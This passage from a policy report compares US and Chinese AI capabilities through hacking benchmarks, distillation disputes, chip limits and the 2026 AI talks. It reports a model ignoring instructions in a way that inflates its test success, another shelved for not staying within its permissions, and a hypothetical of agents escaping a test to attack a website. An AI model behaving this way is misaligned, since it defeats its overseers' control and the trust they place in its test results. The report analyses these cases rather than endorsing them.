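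NIST estimated that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, was about four months behind leading American systems at hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. On this measure, a Chinese developer nearly caught up with the April jump in about four months.

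The Straits Times also reports that GLM-5.3 did less well in tests by Irregular, completing three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical assessment. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. A tester who checked only whether the final answer worked would have counted those cases as successes.

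Japan now tests Chinese models as well. Its AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code. This comparison measures how fast Z.ai is improving rather than how far it is behind American developers.

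A test from November appears to put China in front. The Israeli company A Security had seven models look for weaknesses in web applications it had built for the test, so none could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that in every run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the planted vulnerabilities, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 per cent.

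Each application had 14 vulnerabilities, so 93 per cent is 13 of them and 86 per cent is 12. The American models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, came from Google, xAI and OpenAI but not Anthropic. The Chinese lead is therefore one vulnerability per application over a group that lacked some of the strongest American models. If the American models had their normal safeguards on, refusals may have lowered their scores.

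### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese public bodies also test American models, in the OpenCompass and FlagEval rankings. These rankings compare models' scores but do not by themselves give a lag in months like the one CAISI publishes.

A Chinese institute would also find it hard to copy CAISI's methods. CAISI could download V4 and run it in private, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-5.5. Chinese testers can download American open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b, but these are not the strongest American models. To test the leading closed models, they have to use the developers' services, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially offers in mainland China. Testers who got access anyway would reveal their questions to the developer, so a held-out benchmark would not stay private for long.

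Chinese testers also cannot have the American models' safeguards switched off, as UK AISI and CAISI did, and this would distort their results most in hacking. Beijing can probably measure the everyday abilities of American models quite well by itself, but for hacking it has to rely largely on what Western developers and institutes publish. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the published figure was an average for unnamed models.

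## What public scores leave out

Outsiders can test a model only if its developer lets them use it, and a developer often has a better model than the ones it offers. Public scores can therefore understate what a company, or a country, already has.

### OpenAI's o3 and the wait before release

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's table of models. That wait of 117 days, or 3.8 months, is more than half the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones, which is seven months. OpenAI must have had a working version before the announcement, so it was ahead of its own public products for longer than 117 days.

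Counting from a model's announcement instead of its release can more than double the measured lag between American and Chinese models. On 25 July 2025 Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 145.26 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's table, the first American model to score higher was o3, with 146.76. Alibaba released its model 100 days after OpenAI released o3 but 217 days after OpenAI announced it.

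DeepSeek released R1 after OpenAI had developed a version of o3 in December but before it released o3 in April. OpenAI's best public model at the time was o1. R1 was 3 points behind o1, or 2.4 months at the American rate of progress, and 7.4 points behind o3, or 5.9 months. The longer estimate assumes that o3 was as capable in December as it was when released. OpenAI had four months to improve it, so R1 was probably between 2.4 and 5.9 months behind OpenAI's best model.

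Chinese developers also finish models before they release them, so a long American wait doesn't prove that the true lag is longer than the public one. For two models of equal capability,

true lag = public lag + American wait − Chinese wait

where each wait runs from the day a developer has the model to the day it releases it. With a public lag of seven months, an American wait of four and a Chinese wait of one, the true lag is ten months. If both developers wait four months, it stays at seven.

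The companies do not publish how long they wait before releasing a model. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and made it available to customers immediately. *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) gave 27 July as the expected release date for the weights. Neither date shows how long Moonshot had been testing K3 internally before the announcement.

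### American models that outsiders could not use

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in Britain and the United States instead of releasing it to everyone, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Much about the model was still public. UK AISI reported the jump in its hacking ability, and Anthropic later published its success rate at writing attacks. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". The model also alarmed both governments enough to revive the idea of an emergency channel.

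Outsiders soon had a rough substitute for Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its paying users that month and claimed it had many of the same capabilities, though with safeguards. In this case, the best public model was probably only weeks behind the best private one.

Less was public about GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. A foreign government can therefore learn why the model was shelved but has no score to compare. The scores of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, are a plausible minimum, although a new version can lose some abilities while gaining others.

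Outsiders could examine the mathematics model's work even though OpenAI had not released the model. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that the model had written, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician in Beijing can verify such a proof without trusting OpenAI, which makes it firmer evidence than a self-reported score. The manuscripts establish a minimum for the model's mathematical ability. However, a collection of successes does not give a success rate, and mathematics is only one field, so the manuscripts cannot be converted into a lead in months.

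### What China may be holding back

Some leading Chinese models are closed. Tom's Hardware notes that Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a service in 2025 and did the same with Qwen 4 in 2026. Foreign testers can still send questions to these models, but any held-out tasks they sent would no longer be private, as with closed American models.

Labs could conceal finished models by releasing them late, but the known delays have other explanations. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based partly on unnamed sources, said that Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the launch could now slip into 2027. This suggests that Z.ai was still training the model, not withholding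 a finished one. One source expected Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027.

The evidence for a secret state programme is much weaker. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Los Angeles Times that people in American AI circles find it hard to believe China is not pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They wonder whether China's emphasis on practical applications is cover for a programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Sheehan offered no evidence for their suspicion. The newspaper reported that most insiders take Beijing's guidance to its companies at face value.

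A hidden programme at the frontier would also need large numbers of advanced chips. According to Remler, leaders of China's top developers have complained openly about a shortage of computing power, and some have said that they may never catch up. A smaller secret military system is more plausible, since either country's armed forces could adapt an open-weight model without telling anyone. The result would not appear on a leaderboard.

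### Public versions and refusals

Even a released model may be able to do more than its public version will. Without safeguards, the leading American models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking benchmark, while Kimi K3 never did. If the public versions refused four-fifths of such requests, regardless of difficulty, an ordinary customer would measure an American lead of four tasks instead of 20.

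The lead of 20 tasks is the better guide to what the American government could do, because the government may be able to use a version without those safeguards. The lead of four is closer to what a criminal with a normal account could do. Developers can tighten or relax safeguards without changing a model's name, so two honest testers may get different results from the same closed model a month apart. Refusals matter much less for mathematics or ordinary programming, where customers rarely ask for anything dangerous.

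### Where a capability came from

A score doesn't show whether a developer worked out a method itself or relied on distillation, which means training its model on a rival's answers. The difference matters for forecasting how much Chinese developers will slow down under tighter American controls.

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal distillation platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said officials were finding watermarks of American models on many Chinese ones.

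Moonshot responded to rumours about K3 on 21 July, before Kratsios made his accusation. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), published by China's National Business Daily, reports the response of Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers. He said K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture and not from copying an existing model. One of the changes was a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Huang claimed that it made 20 trillion tokens of training data as effective as 40 trillion. Hamit found no public response to Kratsios by 23 July, and four months later The Business Times was still citing the July denial.

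On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the accusations lacked any actual evidence. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying it understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence. Others thought Fable had come out too recently to be the main source of K3's abilities. According to 李, Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive who attacked K3's release, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. His concession carries some weight because he works for a competitor.

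The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that Moonshot trained on answers from older Claude models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that in February 2026, months before K3, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. AI Under Heaven's *Moonshot, Revisited* describes a test by the researcher Greenblatt that also pointed to an older Claude model rather than Fable. However, Anthropic is also a competitor, and outsiders cannot inspect its account records.

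Huang's denial and the narrower claim can both be true, because architecture determines how efficiently a model learns, while distillation supplies some of the material it learns from. *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that K3's published technical details answer the accusation. The training data and methods would settle the question, but Moonshot had not disclosed them at launch, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* points out.

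Distilled answers are far too few to build a model's basic knowledge, but they could be very useful in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to carry out particular tasks. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 3.4 million exchanges contain about 7 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, nearly 5,000 times as many. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly expects measures against distillation to affect updates to existing models first, and limits on computing power to affect the large training runs behind new flagships.

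In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. One of the unnamed sources in The Business Times said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5. Another said that Moonshot had turned to distilling models from Google and Meta. If these accounts are right, Chinese models' summer scores depended partly on access to American models that was already shrinking. The effect of reduced access will be hard to isolate, because an American rule on overseas computing took effect on 19 November and will slow the same companies.

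On 19 October, Washington sanctioned five Chinese entities for the alleged theft of trade secrets related to Google's AI, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). These sanctions concerned a separate allegation, so they do not show that the accusation against Moonshot was correct.

### Chips, running copies and military use

A benchmark measures what one model can do, usually on a handful of tasks. A country's strength in AI also depends on how many copies it can run. If two countries had equally capable models, but one could run a million copies and the other only ten thousand, the first would be much stronger.

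The public rarely learns how many copies of a model a company can run. Moonshot accidentally gave a hint when it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions within about 48 hours of K3's release because demand was close to the limit of its computers. K3 was then at the top of a coding leaderboard, but its score did not measure how much capacity the company had left to run it.

Chip specifications give a rough idea of the difference between American and Chinese hardware. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (2 × 10^15 operations a second) and Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50 petaflops, so by that measure it takes 25 Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. But Nvidia's chip reads its memory only about five times as fast, and memory speed often limits how quickly a language model produces text. Huawei's disadvantage in running a finished model could therefore be much smaller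 than 25 to 1.

Outsiders learn about particular companies' chips mostly from accusations and leaks. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. A company can score highly with either arrangement, but the November rule will affect the companies very differently.

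Scores are even less informative about military use. In November 2024 the American and Chinese governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. A public benchmark cannot show whether either government is complying, because it measures how capable a model is, not where a military installs it.

### How the information could disappear

What each country can learn from public information about the other's AI depends on choices that companies and governments can reverse. Several have already restricted what outsiders can see or test.

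| Date | Restriction | Effect on outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a service | They could not run the model privately |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Most could not test the model at all |
| October 2026 | Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation | Large batches of test questions may look suspicious |
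| By November 2026 | Alibaba offered Qwen 4 only as a service | They could not run the model privately |

The defences against distillation may have the widest effect. Developers now obscure their models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers, because competitors can train on them. This also takes away one way for independent researchers to check whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. Fudan University (2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to coordinate against distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A foreign tester who loses access to one company's models could therefore lose access to the others'.

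In July 2026, Washington was debating how tightly to control access to the best American models and whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). That week, the Trump administration defended open-weight models in general but accused Moonshot of distillation, according to *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026). Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. If Chinese developers closed their models and blocked American users, CAISI would face much the same obstacles that Chinese testers face with GPT-5.5.

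Companies can also decline to cooperate. Z.ai did not respond to the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. This did little to hinder measurement of its models' capabilities, because anyone could download and test them. A closed developer that refused to work with an institute would be harder to evaluate, especially if its terms of service banned independent testing.

Huang has said that Moonshot has kept to its open-source approach since Kimi K2 and will not change it, according to 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面*. This stated intention does not bind Moonshot, and Alibaba's decision to keep its largest models closed suggests that a company's commercial reasons for openness can weaken.

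Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the existing evidence would survive a change of policy, but it would soon be out of date. Slower releases would also leave outsiders with older evidence, even without new secrecy. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, so its newest flagship is on average three months old. If the loss of overseas computing stretches that interval to a year, the average age will rise to six months, and foreign governments will have to guess for longer what Moonshot can do.

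## How markets and governments reacted, from DeepSeek to the 2026 talks

Investors can take weeks to react to public information. On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, fell by 17 per cent because investors were worried about DeepSeek. Nvidia lost about $589 billion in value, a record one-day loss for any company at the time. DeepSeek had published most of the information behind these worries at least a week before the fall, and some of it a month before.

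### DeepSeek's releases before the crash

DeepSeek's Chinese competitors reacted first. When the company released its V2 model in May 2024, it charged so little that Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance cut their own prices within weeks, but few people on Wall Street paid attention.

On 20 November 2024, DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of its reasoning model R1, on its website. The company claimed it matched OpenAI's o1-preview, released ten weeks earlier, on two mathematics benchmarks. Anyone could try the model, but DeepSeek had not released the weights, so outsiders could not study it closely.

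V3 followed on 26 December, with open weights and a long technical report. In the report, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. About 96 per cent of the hours went on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

That figure covered only the official training of V3 and, as DeepSeek stated, left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. A calculation based on rent also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Both numbers can be right, because the first covers the training of one model and the second covers the purchase of hardware.

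Specialists noticed V3 at once. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, remarked on its tiny budget on the day of the release. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a paper on its training. R1 was one to four months behind the American frontier, depending on how the lag is counted. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1's output as DeepSeek charged for R1's.

### Why investors reacted a week late

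Economists usually check whether news moved a share price with an event study. They compare the share's actual return with the return they would expect from the movement of the whole market:

abnormal return = actual return − *β* × market return

Here *β* is how strongly the share normally moves with the market. The table applies the formula to Nvidia's closing prices, using the S&P 500 index of large American companies as the market and assuming a *β* of 2.

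| Period | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 24 January, which includes R1's release | +3.6% | +1.7% | about 0 |
| 27 January | −17.0% | −1.5% | −14% |

An event study of the release week would find no effect. The result for 27 January probably understates the shock, because Nvidia made up 6 to 7 per cent of the index and caused about two-thirds of its fall.

V3's training cost cannot have been new information on 27 January, but more people knew about it by then. Over the weekend DeepSeek's free app reached the top of Apple's American download chart, so investors with no technical training could try R1 and read about its cost in the general press. Some investors may have understood V3 in December but seen no reason to sell until they expected others to sell too.

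Many also misunderstood the cost, comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million for one training run with the billions that American companies were spending on research, staff and data centres. Dario Amodei of Anthropic objected to the comparison two days after the crash. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, not hundreds of times. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and used the same essay to call for stricter export controls, but V3's own technical report supports his point that the $5.6 million left out other costs.

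The fall in Nvidia's share price is also a poor measure of how investors rated Chinese AI. Apple's shares rose by about 3 per cent the same day. Apple spent much less on AI data centres than its largest rivals, so it stood to benefit from cheap models. Investors seem to have feared mainly that developers would need fewer chips, and an American breakthrough in efficiency could just as easily have reduced that need.

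Nvidia's shares regained about 9 per cent the next day and returned to their earlier price in June. The recovery is consistent with an overreaction, although plenty of other news affected the price in those months. Investors had made their judgement without knowing what it cost DeepSeek to turn V3 into R1. The company did not publish that figure, $294,000, until September 2025.

### Washington's response in 2025

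On the day of the crash, President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. The effect of the published results on policy is harder to establish, since Washington was already tightening export controls. A week before R1's release, the outgoing Biden administration had issued a rule limiting exports of AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May.

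In February, members of Congress introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek's app from federal devices. In April, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on the company. *DeepSeek Unmasked* accused it of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, distilling American models and using restricted Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's success was clearly the reason for the report, but none of these accusations depends on a benchmark score. A much weaker model with as many American users would have raised the same concern about data.

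The evidence that DeepSeek influenced decisions on chips is weaker, because it rests only on timing. DeepSeek did influence the debate. At the end of January the select committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat cited it in a letter asking the White House to consider restricting Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. In April the government began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China. But according to Nvidia's filing to investors, officials gave a different reason, the risk that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

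Three months later the administration reversed course, and Nvidia announced that it would receive licences. Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology, and officials linked the sales to a trade deal over rare earths. By December the chipmaker AMD held licences to sell some of its MI308 chips to China and was prepared to pay the government 15 per cent, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). Lawmakers had just kept limits on chip sales out of a defence bill. Later that month Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200.

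Chinese models had kept improving during those months, yet American policy first became stricter and then looser. Published scores could support either choice. Supporters of export controls could argue that DeepSeek would have done even better with more chips, while Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, could argue that China would build its own chips if American companies did not sell them.

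The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had a more direct effect on what the public could learn. Under the plan, CAISI, the government's testing institute, was to evaluate leading Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's positions. In June, Lutnick had already assigned CAISI to compare American and foreign capabilities. DeepSeek's popularity was an obvious reason to want such tests, and CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models in its first report that September. However, the link between R1 and these tests is inferred from their subject and timing.

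### Beijing's response in 2025

The Chinese leadership noticed DeepSeek before Wall Street did. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January, the day the company released R1, and attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and business leaders the following month.

When several governments restricted the app in February, China's foreign ministry replied that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally. It also accused those governments of stretching the idea of national security for political ends. In March, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented Chinese technology as proof that blockades and suppression lead to innovation. Amodei had cited DeepSeek's success as a reason to strengthen export controls, but Wang treated it as evidence that they had failed.

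China's official position on chips was more restrained. When a reporter asked in December 2025 whether China would buy AMD's chips, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said only that he hoped the United States would help keep supply chains stable, Pakistan Today reported.

### A quiet reception for V4 and alarm over Kimi K3

DeepSeek's V4 caused much less excitement in April 2026. Three fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations agreed that it trailed the best American models, but they drew different lessons from it. Two of them cited estimates that it was about seven months behind.

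Chris McGuire concluded that export controls were working, noting that DeepSeek did not have enough chips to offer V4-Pro to most customers. American officials asserted that DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and V4's technical report, unlike V3's, did not name the chips used in training. McGuire expected that closing the loopholes in the controls would widen the American lead to years.

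Michael Horowitz thought the more important contest was over which country's models people adopt, and that the comparison with the frontier was the wrong one to make. V4 was at least four times cheaper than its American competitors, and Chinese models already had more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Jessica Brandt recommended sanctions on companies that practise distillation.

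A seven-month lag does not show whether export controls work, because nobody knows how long the lag would have been without them. The controls added six months if Chinese developers would otherwise have been one month behind, but nothing if they would have been seven months behind anyway. McGuire's stronger evidence is the chip shortage, which suggests one way the controls could slow DeepSeek down.

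Kimi K3 drew a stronger reaction three months later. The White House science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling an American model, and officials debated whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models. The table compares the reactions with estimates of how far behind each model was.

| Model | Release | Estimated lag | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 1 to 4 months | Record one-day loss for Nvidia |
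| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months (DeepSeek) or 8 months (CAISI) | Muted |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months (scaling01) | White House accusation and debate over restrictions |

The order of the reactions matches the order of the lags, but the lag estimates come from different methods, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. The differences in lag also seem too small to explain such different reactions, and surprise probably mattered more. By the time of V4, investors had known for over a year that Chinese developers could build strong models cheaply, and DeepSeek had admitted that V4 was behind.

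Kimi K3 went straight to first place on a coding leaderboard, which made an easier headline than an admitted lag. Claude Mythos Preview had also changed the politics. It showed how well an AI model could hack, which gave officials more reason to fear an open-weight model only a few months behind the American frontier. The accusation of distillation cannot explain the difference alone. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House had made a similar accusation against Chinese companies the day before V4 came out, but it did not name Moonshot's model and attracted less attention.

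In the British and American hacking test, Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, and the best American models did so far more often. Someone interested in the race would see a comfortable American lead, but someone defending a company's network might worry more about the single success, because an attacker can keep trying and the American lead would not make the network any safer. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). The true chance could be much lower against a real network, which would have defenders.

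### The Geneva talks and the revival of May 2026

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. Presidents Biden and Xi reached the agreement on AI and nuclear weapons six months later.

On Epoch AI's index, China's lag peaked at 14 months in the month of the Geneva talks. The two countries can therefore hold talks about AI even when the race is not close. The crash of January 2025 did not lead to new talks. Officials planned the first AI talks under the Trump administration for September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

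The revival began when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that the two countries would work out practices for keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Both governments were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs could misuse AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

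Bessent connected this concern to Claude Mythos Preview. In the interview covered by The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he predicted that Google and OpenAI would also make sudden "step function" gains like Mythos's. He said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix weaknesses in their software.

Private warnings had already drawn Bessent into AI policy. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that financial institutions had told him advanced models could endanger critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve systems through which banks send each other money. Her account relies on unnamed sources, but it explains the Treasury's leading role better than public rankings do. Banks know how old and vulnerable their own software is, which a leaderboard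 can't show even when it identifies a model that is good at programming.

Washington was divided over the talks, though not along party lines. Semafor reported that some people saw value in a channel to Beijing but were still wary of trusting China, while others thought a dialogue could backfire.

### Two explanations for the talks

Bessent told his interviewer that he did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead. He wanted to write rules based on American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world".

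According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington had asked for the 2026 talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. As evidence, they cited the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July.

The public estimates are consistent with both explanations. A lag of about six months means the United States was ahead, as Bessent claimed, but also that China was close enough to worry Americans. Each side could use the same figure to tell its own public that it was negotiating from strength. The Geneva talks give reason to doubt the Chinese explanation as a general rule, since Washington talked to Beijing in 2024, when China was much further behind.

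*US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. His view suggests why the rivalry and the talks could grow together. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to stay ahead, but also a reason to avoid an accident that could damage both countries.

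### The September agreement

China's commerce ministry said that the two countries held their first AI dialogue within the trade negotiations during the eighth round of talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The agenda also included tariff cuts and new councils for trade and investment. Diplomats and security officials had led the earlier Geneva talks, so moving AI to the trade track may have made it easier to exchange concessions on AI for concessions on other subjects.

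Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. On the night of 25 September the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, with its next meeting due by November. The two countries also agreed to create a channel to alert each other to AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to report (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications as well, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

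Beijing welcomed the agreement. Three days later it called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

Until the two governments agree on what counts as an incident, an agreement to open a channel leaves each to decide what to report. Suppose an American developer's agents break out of a test and attack a Chinese website. If the channel covers only incidents that a government considers serious, officials in Washington could decide that this one was too small to mention. If it covers every unauthorised intrusion, they would have to report it even though doing so would embarrass an American company.

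### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November the Treasury released the text of a speech that Bessent had prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit organisation in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two governments to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he also expected exchanges on keeping human judgement in command of AI and said the incident channel would be direct.

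Bessent described an expectation, not an agreed programme. Exchanging test methods would also disclose less than exchanging results. American testers could explain how they give a model access to a simulated network without revealing how well an unreleased American model performed there. Even so, the exchange he described would cover testing before release, when outsiders know least about a model.

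The leaders met as planned in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. After his return, Bessent announced the main result, which he described as an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

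Chinese accounts were more general. Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China promised greater cooperation on AI in its official summary, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. These statements are compatible with Bessent's, but "under human control" is a much looser standard than a human decision before every major operation. Without a joint text, it is hard to know whether the two governments had agreed to the same thing.

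Trump added on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he had just rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported. These positions are compatible because an arrangement between two governments need not give any power to an international body. His support for joint guardrails was still a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any.

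It is less clear whether the dialogue held the meeting due by November. Bessent had said Shenzhen would advance it, but the accounts in AsiaOne and KJZZ describe no separate session. Veja reported that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day the leaders met.

A lack of suitable officials could slow the work further. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how, in both countries, the people who know most about testing AI models often have no power to make policy, and policymakers often lack specialists who can test them. In Washington, for example, no single institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models, approving releases and negotiating with China. CAISI could explain to Chinese testers how it measures hacking ability, but it could not promise that an American company would delay releasing a dangerous model.

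Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Bessent said in an interview after the summit that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead. He added that China had placed few orders for the H200 while it tried to build its own chip industry.

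### What published results contributed

The reception of V4 is the best argument for better estimates. DeepSeek published its own estimate of its lag, independent researchers could download the model and check, and analysts who favoured very different policies agreed that it was behind. This was a large improvement on January 2025, when investors mistook the cost of one training run for the cost of a whole research programme. Part of the improvement came from experience, however, because after the first shock many people had learned to read such reports more carefully, and share prices already reflected some of the risk of Chinese competition.

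Published results also intensified the rivalry, most clearly in what politicians said and in the investigations of DeepSeek and Moonshot. The effect of these results on chip policy is uncertain. Washington restricted the H20 and then allowed its sale while Chinese scores were rising, so the scores alone cannot have determined the policy. People seem to have cited them mainly to support policies they already favored.

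The evidence that public leaderboards produced cooperation is weakest. The Geneva talks came before DeepSeek was well known abroad, and the 2026 talks followed Mythos and the banks' warnings. Berkowitz reads the September agreement as an admission that the two countries are serious competitors, and years of public scores probably helped persuade Washington that China was worth talking to. But officials only needed to know that both countries could build dangerous models, and whether the lag was four months or eight made little difference to that.

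## Theory: does knowing a rival's capability reduce risk?

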